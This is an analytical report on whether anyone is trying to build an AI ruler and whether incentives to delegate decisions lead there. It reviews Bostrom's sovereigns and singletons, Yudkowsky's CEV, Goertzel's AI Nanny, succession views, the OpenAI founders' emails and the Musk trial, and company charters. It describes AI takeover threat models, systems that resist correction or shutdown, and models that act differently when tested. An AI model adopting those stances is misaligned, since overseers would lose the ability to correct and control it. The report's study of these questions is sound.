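# Is anyone building an AI to rule, and do the incentives to use AI managers lead there?

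## What "an AI in charge" would mean

The fear that machines might escape human control is about as old as the computer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of research on artificial intelligence (AI) with more than 100 expert contributors, notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. Today people often confuse two forms of this fear. The first is that a developer might intend to put a single AI in charge of the world or its main institutions. The second is that competition could give companies, agencies and governments incentives to hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, until they reach a similar result that nobody planned.

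Whether anyone is trying to build an AI ruler and whether incentives lead to one are separate questions. Arms races are expensive for every country that joins them, but they happen because each country arms in response to its rivals. Competition over AI could similarly produce a result that no developer wants. Conversely, a developer who did want to install an AI ruler might fail. Heavy delegation can also stop far short of rule. For example, a thousand firms could each leave their work schedules to a different system and still be able to cancel the contract next month.

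### A test with two conditions

"Omnipotent overlord" sets too high a bar for either question. No ruler has ever been omnipotent. Dictators have depended on officials, soldiers and harvests, and nobody doubts that they ruled. A more usable test is that an AI is in charge if

1. its decisions cover the main institutions (governments, courts, armed forces, the financial system, the largest firms), and
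2. no person or body can overrule it, replace it or stop it.

A system "decides" something here when its output settles what happens, whether or not it has a mind. "Can" means able to in practice. A legal right to shut down a system is of little use if the power grid would fail within an hour of the shutdown and nobody remembers how to run the grid by hand.

Many possible systems would meet only one condition. Every ministry in a country might follow the recommendations of one program that the cabinet could still switch off. Or an AI might copy itself between servers so that nobody could stop it, but govern nothing. The second case would be an example of what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They distinguish an active form, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing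 them, from a passive form, in which people come to rely on AI so widely that their own control weakens. The passive form is closer to the question about incentives and to the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people lose influence step by step as institutions stop depending on their participation.

People can also lose control without an AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway. By that definition, a court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence has lost some control over its work, though no AI has acquired any. The paper adds that control is always relative to somebody and to some level of decision. A warehouse worker may have no way to contest the shifts a program assigns her, while her employer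 could drop the program at will. She can reasonably say that the software runs her week, but it still fails the test for being in charge, because that test is whether anyone at all can overrule it.

### Sovereigns and singletons

This debate often uses terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AI systems by how they would work with people. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next. A sovereign uses its own judgement to pursue broad, possibly long-range goals. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares these types by how far the system acts on a set of preferences and how much say people continue to have in what it does.

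The word "sovereign" misleadingly suggests a ruler. According to the guide, an AI that worked in an office and never took over anything would also be a sovereign. The term describes how a system operates, not how far its power extends. The boundary between a genie and a sovereign is thin, since a genie with a sufficiently general command would behave much like a sovereign. In a newer, unrelated usage, governments and companies speak of "sovereign AI" to mean national control over chips, data centres and models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites IBM's version, in which an organisation or nation controls its own AI technology. Here the term has Bostrom's meaning.

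A singleton, by contrast, is defined by its reach. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. These powers correspond closely to the two conditions of the test. A singleton need not be a machine, however. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a universal moral code that its followers enforce on one another. A singleton could also contain as many independent groups with conflicting aims as a liberal democracy does.

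So an AI in charge would be, roughly, a sovereign AI that was also a singleton. One of Bostrom's cases fits the first condition less clearly. He imagines a superintelligent machine that people hardly notice, because it enforces a few background rules, such as those on security, and leaves everything else alone. Its decisions can reasonably be said to "cover" the courts and the treasury if it could override them whenever it chose, even if it never did.

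### Who decides when somebody else signs

Most handovers of decisions are very different from this. They happen inside organisations, one task at a time, and the person who hands over a decision usually keeps the right to take it back. The rest of this report calls this delegation. Whether that right is worth anything is a separate question, and economists had a theory about it before modern AI existed.

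*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. A shop manager who signs every weekly rota that a scheduling program proposes keeps her formal authority over the rota but has lost most of her real authority. In the paper's account, this happens because of a difference in information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but if she knows much less than he does and their aims are not too far apart, she does better to approve it than to risk picking something worse.

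Their model makes the reasoning exact. A superior and a subordinate look for a project. She learns what each project would pay with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises ever more steeply as E grows. He learns the same with probability e. Her favourite project is worth B to her. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α, a number above 0 and up to 1, measures how well their interests agree. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If she is not and he is, she approves his. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

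E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

Suppose that the scheduling program always has a proposal ready (e = 1), that its rotas are on average worth 80% of the manager's ideal (α = 0.8), and that she properly checks one week in ten (E = 0.1). Ignoring the time she spends checking, she gets 0.1B + 0.9 × 0.8B, or 0.82B. If she checked every other week, five times as often, she would get 0.90B, which is only about a tenth more. With the program's contribution held fixed, an extra unit of checking is worth B(1 − eα), which shrinks towards zero as the program becomes more reliable and its aims come closer to hers. A manager who signs without reading may therefore have worked out that checking more isn't worth her time.

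According to Aghion and Tirole, real authority moves further down a hierarchy when a superior has too many subordinates, when decisions are urgent, or when several superiors must agree before any of them can intervene. These circumstances are familiar from offices that have brought in software to save time. In the model, though, the manager regains real authority whenever she makes the effort to inform herself. She loses it for good only when informing herself becomes too difficult, for instance because the people who knew how to write a rota have left.

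Half of the theory fits software badly. Aghion and Tirole also ask when a superior should give up the formal right to decide, so that she can no longer overrule her subordinate (they reserve the word "delegation" for this). The main reason they give is that an employee works harder at finding good projects if he knows that nobody will override him. A scheduling program doesn't need that motivation. The theory therefore gives firms a strong reason to let software gain real authority, but a much weaker one to give it formal authority.

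When a firm's managers lose authority to an AI system, some of it may go to the vendor that trained the system. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign off on the decisions, and that the vendor has already limited what the system will propose. Customers can change their instructions to it but cannot undo the vendor's training. Park tested this on 20 business decisions with two options each. He compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after alignment, the training that fits a model to the values its vendor has chosen. The aligned version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it good reason to. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were similarly rigid, but this is only indirect evidence of alignment's effect, because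 the companies do not release unaligned versions for comparison.

### Four degrees of delegation

Engineers have graded the independence of machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Four levels are enough to describe who is in charge.

| Degree | The weekly rota | What a person must do to change the outcome |
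|---|---|---|
| The AI advises | The manager writes the rota, with the program's draft beside her | Ignore the draft |
| The AI decides, subject to approval | The program writes the rota, which takes effect when she signs | Refuse to sign |
| The AI decides, subject to veto | The program issues the rota to staff, and she can cancel it | Notice the fault in time and step in |
| The AI decides, with no practical means of reversal | The program issues the rota, and the shop can neither cancel it nor open without it | Nothing available would work |

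Moving from approval to veto reverses the effect of inattention. If the manager does nothing, a rota that needs approval stops, while one that is only subject to a veto goes ahead. These degrees describe rules, though, and in practice an alert manager with a veto has more authority than one who approves everything unread. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) flags the danger of such empty approval for AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as email or a browser. At its fourth level, where the agent asks for a person's approval only at risky moments, the paper lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem.

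Most published scales of AI agent autonomy stop short of an agent that acts without oversight or control. At the top level of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the user is an observer with activity logs and an emergency off switch. The scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) ends with agents that may pass authority on to subordinate agents, but only within set bounds. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares such scales, includes an exception whose highest level is performing all tasks without oversight or control. It adds, citing a 2025 source, that no fully autonomous agent is yet in operation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* places two existing research systems at its own top level: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates research. The two papers don't conflict, because an agent at that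 level can still be switched off by its user and so is not fully autonomous in the other sense.

Few organisations would choose the last degree outright, but they could reach it gradually by dismissing the staff who used to do the work, while keeping the formal right to intervene. A single shop or bank in that position would not meet the test for an AI in charge, which requires the main institutions to depend on the same AI to that degree at the same time.

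### From predicting to building

Statements about AI rule also need sorting, because writers often quote a prediction as if it were an admission of intent. A person may predict that AI will rule, accept that it should or may, aim at it, or build a system and arrange to transfer authority to it. These positions involve increasing commitment, but people don't have to move through them in order. Someone can predict AI rule and dread it, or aim at it while expecting to fail.

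Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he pointed to the long historical movement from bands to city-states to nation states. This is a prediction, not a plan to bring one about, and it isn't specifically about AI rule, since a world government would also count. Acceptance of AI rule is harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues say that some people might direct an AI to undermine human control because they believe less human control would be desirable, but that it is very uncertain how common such motives are.

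The last step requires an arrangement, such as a law, a contract or a technical lock, that both moves decisions to the AI and takes away other people's power to reverse them. Building a very capable AI and giving it a great deal of work is not enough. A builder might also create a sovereign by accident. *Superintelligence 15*, drawing on the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggests this might happen in an attempt to build a question-answering oracle. Such an accident would matter to how dangerous the project is, but it would not mean that the builder had intended to make a sovereign.

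Each kind of evidence covers only part of this. Written proposals and company statements show what people are willing to say they want, but they cannot rule out private plans, and even a sincere statement does not bind the next chief executive. Economic theory can show when delegation would be worthwhile, as in the rota example, but not how often those conditions hold. Experiments with AI managers (systems that make decisions a human manager would make, such as hiring or pricing) show what a particular model did in a particular set-up. They are an unreliable guide to its behaviour elsewhere, especially because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

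Surveys and workplace records provide the closest thing to a count of what employers have delegated, but they capture formal authority better than real authority. A manager who changes one rota in a hundred may have read them all and agreed with ninety-nine, or she may have opened only one. Laws that require a human decision have the same weakness, because they can specify who must sign but can't guarantee that the person has looked. The AI companies' delegation of their own research may be the most informative case, because these companies have access to internal systems more capable than those they sell. It is also the hardest case for outsiders to check, since the companies hold most of the records.

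## Proposals to give one AI lasting authority

Only a handful of people have argued in writing that a single AI should hold lasting authority over the world. The two most detailed proposals came from AI researchers who wanted protection against other people's AI systems. Other writers look forward to AI succeeding humanity. They don't necessarily want one AI to govern anyone, though readers often confuse the two positions.

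### Acting on what humanity would want

Yudkowsky (2004) wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper describes what a superintelligent AI should do if somebody managed to build one safely. In his view, the AI should work out what humanity would want with better information and longer reflection, and act where those wishes agree, rather than follow its makers' orders or a list of moral rules.

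Yudkowsky's starting example is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond that is actually in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his "volition", meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to make the same kind of correction for everyone alive, by working out what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

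To do this, the AI would model each person's mind in as much detail as needed. It would estimate how their views would change with new knowledge, a year of thought or fifty years of growing up among other people. It would also consider the kind of person they want to be. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but would be horrified at himself once the hatred faded, the killing would not count as part of his volition.

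The AI would then compare the results across people. Yudkowsky proposed discounting a wish if it was hard to predict, if it contradicted the person's other wishes, or if the person's present self could not understand it. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Preventing something would require less agreement than bringing it about. If the whole calculation proved too chaotic, the AI was to call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky demoted some of these rules to provisional suggestions because they might make the system too hard to change.

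Yudkowsky wanted to include everyone because he thought the programmers had no claim to a larger vote than anybody else. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were about to build the first superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. An outsider and the programmers could not usefully tell each other which values to adopt, but each could advise the other to distrust their present opinions and include all of humanity. A project that followed this advice would also give people less reason to fight over who wrote the program. Yudkowsky also expected moral views to keep improving, as they had since the days when slavery seemed normal, so he did not want to make the morals of 2004 permanent.

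He denied that this amounted to handing humanity's destiny to an outside god. The AI would first work out what should replace it, which might be a different AI, a legislature, a constitution or nothing at all. He also expected direct voting to take over as people became wiser. In the meantime, he imagined a small set of background rules that would resemble laws of nature more than regulations. Even so, the system would meet both conditions for an AI in charge while it ran. Its rules would reach every institution, and once it had started, no one outside it, including the programmers, could overrule it.

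One objection is that nobody would have agreed to this, because the AI would act on a prediction of what people would want instead of asking them. Yudkowsky held human helpers to a stricter standard. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thought, a friend should leave it there. He thought an AI needed different precautions, since people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and have evolved to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". But this exempts the AI from the stricter standard only if its predictions are much better than a friend's and people accept a good prediction as a substitute for being asked, and neither is obvious.

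He acknowledged that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to prevent this with a bill of rights, because writing his own into the system would amount to taking over the world, and he expected at least three in ten of the rights he chose to be mistakes. Instead, he would let the programmers stop the system but not steer it. They could abandon the project at any time before the final start, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no.

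Errors discovered after the system starts are harder to handle. Yudkowsky replied that the system would be designed to replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were against it. This would correct a mistake about morality if the extrapolation worked. If the extrapolation were faulty, the system would be using the same faulty process to check for errors. He did not plan to trust any design until he had seen it work, but it is hard to see how anyone could fully test a system of this kind before running it.

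### Bostrom's case for and against a sovereign

Yudkowsky's AI would have been what Bostrom later called a sovereign. *Superintelligence* compares sovereigns with oracles and genies as ways to keep a superintelligence safe. Because an oracle only answers questions, its builders could seal it off from the world and give it modest goals. They could also put the same question to several oracles that had no contact with one another, and accept an answer only if all of them agreed. A genie needs access to the world, so it would be much harder to seal off, but it could still have modest goals, whereas a sovereign could not be sealed off or limited to modest goals.

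So far the oracle looks safest and the sovereign most dangerous. But Bostrom thought the genie's most attractive feature, that its owner can tell it to stop, was largely an illusion. A genie that came to treat its current command as its final goal would ignore any later order to abandon it. Previewing the results of each command would not make a genie clearly safer than a sovereign either, because a sovereign could offer previews too. *Superintelligence 15* adds that any preview would have to leave out most details, and an AI that had misunderstood its owner's values might not know which ones to include.

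Bostrom's main argument for a sovereign is that it could be built to give no person or group special influence, and to resist later attempts to change its purpose. Oracles and genies, by contrast, would give enormous power to whoever controlled them. OpenAI's founders discussed a similar fear of dictatorship in their emails. A sovereign's goal could be abstract, such as whatever is fairest, without anyone knowing in advance what that would involve. Bostrom compared this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules for a society without knowing their own place in it. Rivals might find it easier to agree on building the AI if they could not tell whom it would favour.

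He also saw a danger in the modest goals that make oracles and genies look safe. An AI that places great weight on minimising its own impact, for example, has slightly different goals from its builders. Careful design might make the difference harmless, but a sovereign that shared its builders' ultimate aims would avoid it altogether.

A sovereign that resists tampering could stop an honest engineer from repairing its goals as well as a dictator from rewriting them, so its builders would have to get those goals right the first time. Bostrom compared the types of AI without advocating a sovereign, and he left open which type would be safest. He also pointed out that one type can turn into another. For instance, an oracle could answer a question by printing the source code for a genie.

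### Why Yudkowsky changed course

LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* records that Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. But in 2004 he kept the proposed process for choosing a future, while warning that he might scrap it within a year. He regretted having confused that process with a description of a pleasant future.

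More importantly, he later came to think that sovereigns may be impossibly hard to build in practice, according to another LessWrong wiki article, on "task-based AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle most kinds of intellectual work, and a task-based AGI is roughly Bostrom's genie. It would carry out limited orders using limited effort and resources, and could check with its users before acting. It would not have to identify the best long-term future for humanity or improve itself without limit. According to the article, choosing this design might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

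A task-based AI might still be powerful enough for what the article calls a pivotal act, an intervention large enough to change the whole situation. An often-discussed example is preventing anyone else from building a dangerous superintelligence. People could then take their time over the questions that *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* would have left to a machine. The disadvantage is that users could be tempted to misuse a task-based AI for as long as it ran, while the temptation to corrupt a sovereign would arise chiefly during its development, before anyone had gained special power from it.

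By 2023 Yudkowsky was arguing against building superintelligence at all. In an essay for *Time*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the largest AI training runs. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that developers cannot give a superintelligence the goals they intend with anything like present methods, and that building one this way would cause human extinction.

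This is less of a reversal than it seems, because in 2004 he had already written that choosing a good goal was easier than getting an AI to keep any chosen goal without wiping out humanity. Anyone who thinks the harder problem is still unsolved has little reason to start the machine, however good the goal. Still, the inventor of the best-known plan for a benevolent sovereign no longer supports trying to build it now.

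### A guardian with a time limit

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Goertzel, an AI researcher who ran two small technology companies, proposed a less ambitious machine that he thought people could build within a couple of decades. He thought nobody could stop technology from advancing, and that it would let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, faster than governments could monitor them. He also opposed a permanent ban on new technology. He concluded that humanity might need a guardian while it worked out how to create a much more powerful AI safely.

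The AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, "as far above humans as humans are above apes". It would have access to surveillance systems around the world and control a large force of robots. Its preset goals would include preventing dangerous technologies and helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would have a strong inhibition against changing those goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.

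The AI Nanny would also have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, rather than return it to human governments. Goertzel chose the number for convenience, and suggested that people might launch the Nanny again if they had not solved the hard problems by then. In a later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considered a version that would permanently block vastly superhuman AI. The 200-year limit makes the proposal less extreme than permanent rule by one machine, but only the Nanny's own programming would enforce it.

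Goertzel answered only "Oops" to the question of what would happen if somebody discovered a fatal flaw soon after the Nanny took over, when it was too late to undo the mistake. He said more about the risk that the AI would misinterpret its goals. One of those goals would be to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood the others. He admitted that it might misunderstand this goal too, and recommended gaining experience with the system before giving it too much power. He argued that the question was whether the alternatives were any better.

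That argument works only if the Nanny is much easier to build than a safe superintelligence. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Goertzel thought the hardest problem was keeping an AI's goals intact while it radically redesigned itself, which the Nanny would not do. That answers part of the objection, but even an AI that never changes its goals must start with the right ones. The Nanny would have to work out what a strong majority would oppose if they were better informed, which is a smaller version of Yudkowsky's calculation.

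Goertzel acknowledged that not everyone would consent. Either one party would install the Nanny without asking the rest of the world, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they did in 2011. He preferred an open, international and democratic project, partly to reduce the risk that its developers would hide a command giving them control. Even then, the rule against defying a strong majority would apply only once the Nanny was running, so it could not settle who had the right to switch it on. He called the idea odious, compared it to government, and said he was asking people to think about it, not to start building it.

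### Successors rather than rulers

Goertzel's essay also describes the views of his friend and fellow AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who expected advanced AI to make humanity obsolete. De Garis contrasted "Terrans", who put human survival first, with "Cosmists", who would accept humanity's disappearance if our AI successors were more intelligent and creative, and perhaps more ethical. The Cosmist hope is more radical than the AI Nanny, but it isn't a plan for government, because a Cosmist future might contain many AI systems and no people to govern.

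The best-known scientist to welcome succession is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he urged people to prepare for the change instead of resisting it. He explained why in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

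Each of these steps is a prediction, and even if they are all correct, they don't show that the outcome would be good. Sutton welcomes it for a further reason, which is that he regards AI systems as humanity's offspring. The argument doesn't call for a single ruler. Its first step relies on there being no central authority, and Sutton has opposed central control over the goals of AI systems.

Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, comes closer to wanting AI rule. His "worthy successor" is an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would prefer to have it, rather than humanity, control government and life's future. He presents this as a standard that a future AI would have to meet, and supports international coordination to slow the race towards AGI until people understand how to meet it. This partly answers the objection that a bad successor could not be removed,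 but it doesn't settle who may decide that a successor is worthy on behalf of people who would rather not have one.

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future, which he registered in California in 2015. According to its filings, its purpose was to develop and promote a god based on AI. In 2017 he told *Wired* that he expected a machine much cleverer than people to take charge eventually, and that he wanted the transition to be peaceful. He hoped the machine would treat humans as respected elders. He was predicting and accepting AI rule, and making some preparation for good relations afterwards. Levandowski closed the church around the end of 2020 and gave its funds, about $175,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation. In 2023 he said he was reviving it.

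### What each project had besides an argument

An actual attempt to install an AI ruler would need a technical design, a team, about as much computing power as a leading AI laboratory, and a plan for transferring authority. The proposals had very little of this.

| Proposal | Design | Team | Computing power on that scale | Plan for transferring authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent Extrapolated Volition | A goal, with no technical method | A small non-profit | No | Start the AI, perhaps after a Last Judge approves |
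| Bostrom's sovereign | A category, not a system | None | No | None |
| AI Nanny | A list of features and goals | None dedicated to it | No | Installation by one party or by cooperating governments |
| Sutton's succession | Research on learning agents, not on a ruler | Small research groups | No | None |
| Faggella's worthy successor | Criteria for a future AI | None building one | No | International coordination first |
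| Way of the Future | None published | A church, not a laboratory | No | A peaceful transition, with no mechanism |

Yudkowsky said that his essay did not explain how to build the AI, and he listed funding and people among the things the project still had to find. Goertzel had a research programme in general AI, but his essay only sketched a class of systems. His two routes to installing the AI come closest to a political plan of anything in the table, but he didn't say which governments would cooperate or how one party would overcome the others. Only a few AI companies and governments could supply the computing power today, and none of these proposals was an official plan of any of them.

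## What the leading AI companies say they intend

No leading AI company has announced a plan to put an AI in charge of the world, and several have promised in writing to guard against it. Companies have obvious reasons to make such promises, so this section starts with what some of their founders wrote to one another in private.

### The founders' emails

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders included Sam Altman, now its chief executive; Greg Brockman, now its president; the researcher Ilya Sutskever; and Elon Musk, who provided most of the early money. Musk left the board in 2018, launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. The lawsuit made many of the founders' early emails public.

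They had started OpenAI largely out of fear of Google, which in 2014 had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis. In 2015 Altman told Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI from arriving, and that somebody other than Google should build it first. Musk suggested calling the new laboratory "Freemind". Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes an email in which he contrasted the name with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that in February 2016 he complained that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

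Musk used that phrase when answering a question from Brockman about salaries, and he gave DeepMind as a reason to pay researchers more. Read alone, the phrase accuses DeepMind of planning a machine ruler, but Musk cited no plan or document. Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too* (2026) reports that when lawyers questioned Musk in 2025, he said he had feared "a unipolar world where any one person would control AI", and that the person he had in mind was Hassabis. So he was describing the danger of one person controlling AI, rather than of an AI that nobody controlled.

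By September 2017 his colleagues had the same fear about Musk. The founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise the billions they thought they needed. Musk wanted to appoint four directors, with three other seats going in practice to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 members, or to 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". Four seats of 16 would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum. He also wanted all but one of the directors to agree before anyone could join or leave the board. Once the board had grown, the other directors could have outvoted Musk's appointees on ordinary matters, but any two of his appointees could have blocked a change in membership.

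A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email that OpenAI (2024) later published in its own defence. They warned Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want to control the final system, yet he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge. They wrote that OpenAI existed partly to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Hassabis might create, and that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could create one instead. They also had questions for Altman, including how AGI was connected to his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

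The dictator in this email is whoever controls the AI. In Bostrom's terms, the founders feared a genie with one master more than a genie with several. Altman's first plan, in June 2015, was for five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, to decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever the answer wasn't obvious. According to Brockman's notes from a 2017 meeting, Musk wondered how to find the people "who should decide the fate of the world". Mother Jones objects that a dozen or so people who meet Musk's standard of morality do not make a democracy. That is fair, and such a board might govern very badly, but people would still be in charge, with the AI as their tool.

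### What the 2026 trial added

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reported that Musk and Altman each said he had wanted AGI to benefit humanity without any one person controlling it, and that each side accused the other man of seeking that control. Altman testified that the founders thought no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

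Altman testified that the other founders asked Musk what would happen if he died while in control. Musk reportedly answered that he hadn't thought about it much, but that maybe he should pass control to his children. Altman also said that Musk promised to hold control only in the early days but refused to sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman was a defendant with a strong interest in making Musk look dangerous. Even if his account was accurate, it described Musk's children inheriting control of an AI, not an AI ruling.

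The exhibits on control that Field describes are consistent with this, and none of them is a plan for an AI to govern anybody. In August 2017 Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, wrote down what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. Their one fixed demand was an "ironclad" agreement that no individual would have absolute control of AGI, with power over the company spread out after the first two or three years. Musk called this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company.

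This is better evidence than a press release because each side had lawyers looking for the most damaging things the other had written. If they had found a serious proposal for a machine ruler, they would probably have used it. But they weren't looking for one, since Musk's case was about a charity's money and purpose, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told them not to turn it into a trial about the dangers of AI. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported after two weeks that no smoking gun had appeared, but this referred to the legal dispute. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The verdict did not settle which of Musk and Altman had wanted to control AGI.

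The person in these records who came closest to welcoming AI rule is Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Musk said in his deposition that Page had described AI as "our successors" and called Musk a "speciesist" for worrying about what would happen to people. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk repeated the "speciesist" remark on the witness stand. Musk is not a neutral witness, but the physicist Max Tegmark, who saw the two men argue, gave a similar account in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). They describe Page as expecting digital minds to succeed humanity and seeing no good reason to object. That view resembles Sutton's, but it is very different from wanting to appoint an AI to govern.

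DeepMind's record doesn't support Musk's charge. A nervous competitor could read a bid for world power into its early slogan, which was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, but Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes Hassabis as more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years seeking more independence from Google because they thought no single company should control AI so powerful, which was very close to the reasoning of OpenAI's founders. Google turned them down. Hassabis might have wanted the independence for his own ends, but the only evidence of that in the emails is his rivals' suspicions.

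### Who has the last word on paper

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, some months after the quarrel with Musk. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The promise about power directly addresses the founders' old fear. But OpenAI gave no outside body the right to overrule its view of what benefits everyone, so the Charter depends on the company's judgement of its own conduct.

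OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the business that has built a product on the model, then those of the user. The model may not adopt goals of its own beyond what those instructions require. The spec bars it from pursuing self-preservation, avoiding shutdown, or accumulating computing power or money as ends in themselves. Versions since late 2025 add that humanity should be in control of how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. A model that followed these rules would carry out instructions from many customers within limits set by OpenAI, rather than rule over them.

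In early 2026 Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, published an 84-page constitution for its model, Claude. The Business Times' *Will companies ever be run by an AI CEO?* describes it as a vision for Claude's character. Anthropic relies less on fixed rules than OpenAI does and more on giving Claude good values and trusting its judgement. This sounds like training a sovereign in Bostrom's sense, except that for now Anthropic asks Claude to put a very high priority on not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down.

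Anthropic also writes in the constitution that one of the worst outcomes would be a global takeover, either by AIs whose goals conflict with humanity's or by a group of people using AI to seize power illegitimately. That group could include Anthropic's employees or the company itself. One of the few things Claude must never do is help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. Anthropic reasons that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and clerks, who could refuse to cooperate, and that AI systems could make those people unnecessary. It therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that a dictator would need.

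Anthropic says Claude should withdraw its help if a faction inside the company tries to seize power, but should not resist retraining or shutdown even then. The faction could therefore try to train a more obedient model. Anthropic accepts this risk because it thinks an AI that decides for itself when to resist its overseers is more dangerous. That may be the right choice while nobody can verify an AI's values, but it makes the model's refusal only one safeguard, and someone outside the company would have to supply others.

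Anthropic expects to let AIs do more on their own as people gain reasons to trust them. It considers giving AIs high-stakes power that people could not take back a much larger step, and warns that society might take that step unwisely or by accident. It wants to avoid such decisions now wherever possible, but leaves open the possibility that people might one day choose to give an AI irrevocable authority. Of the large companies' documents, Anthropic's comes closest to discussing the last of the four degrees of delegation as a real possibility.

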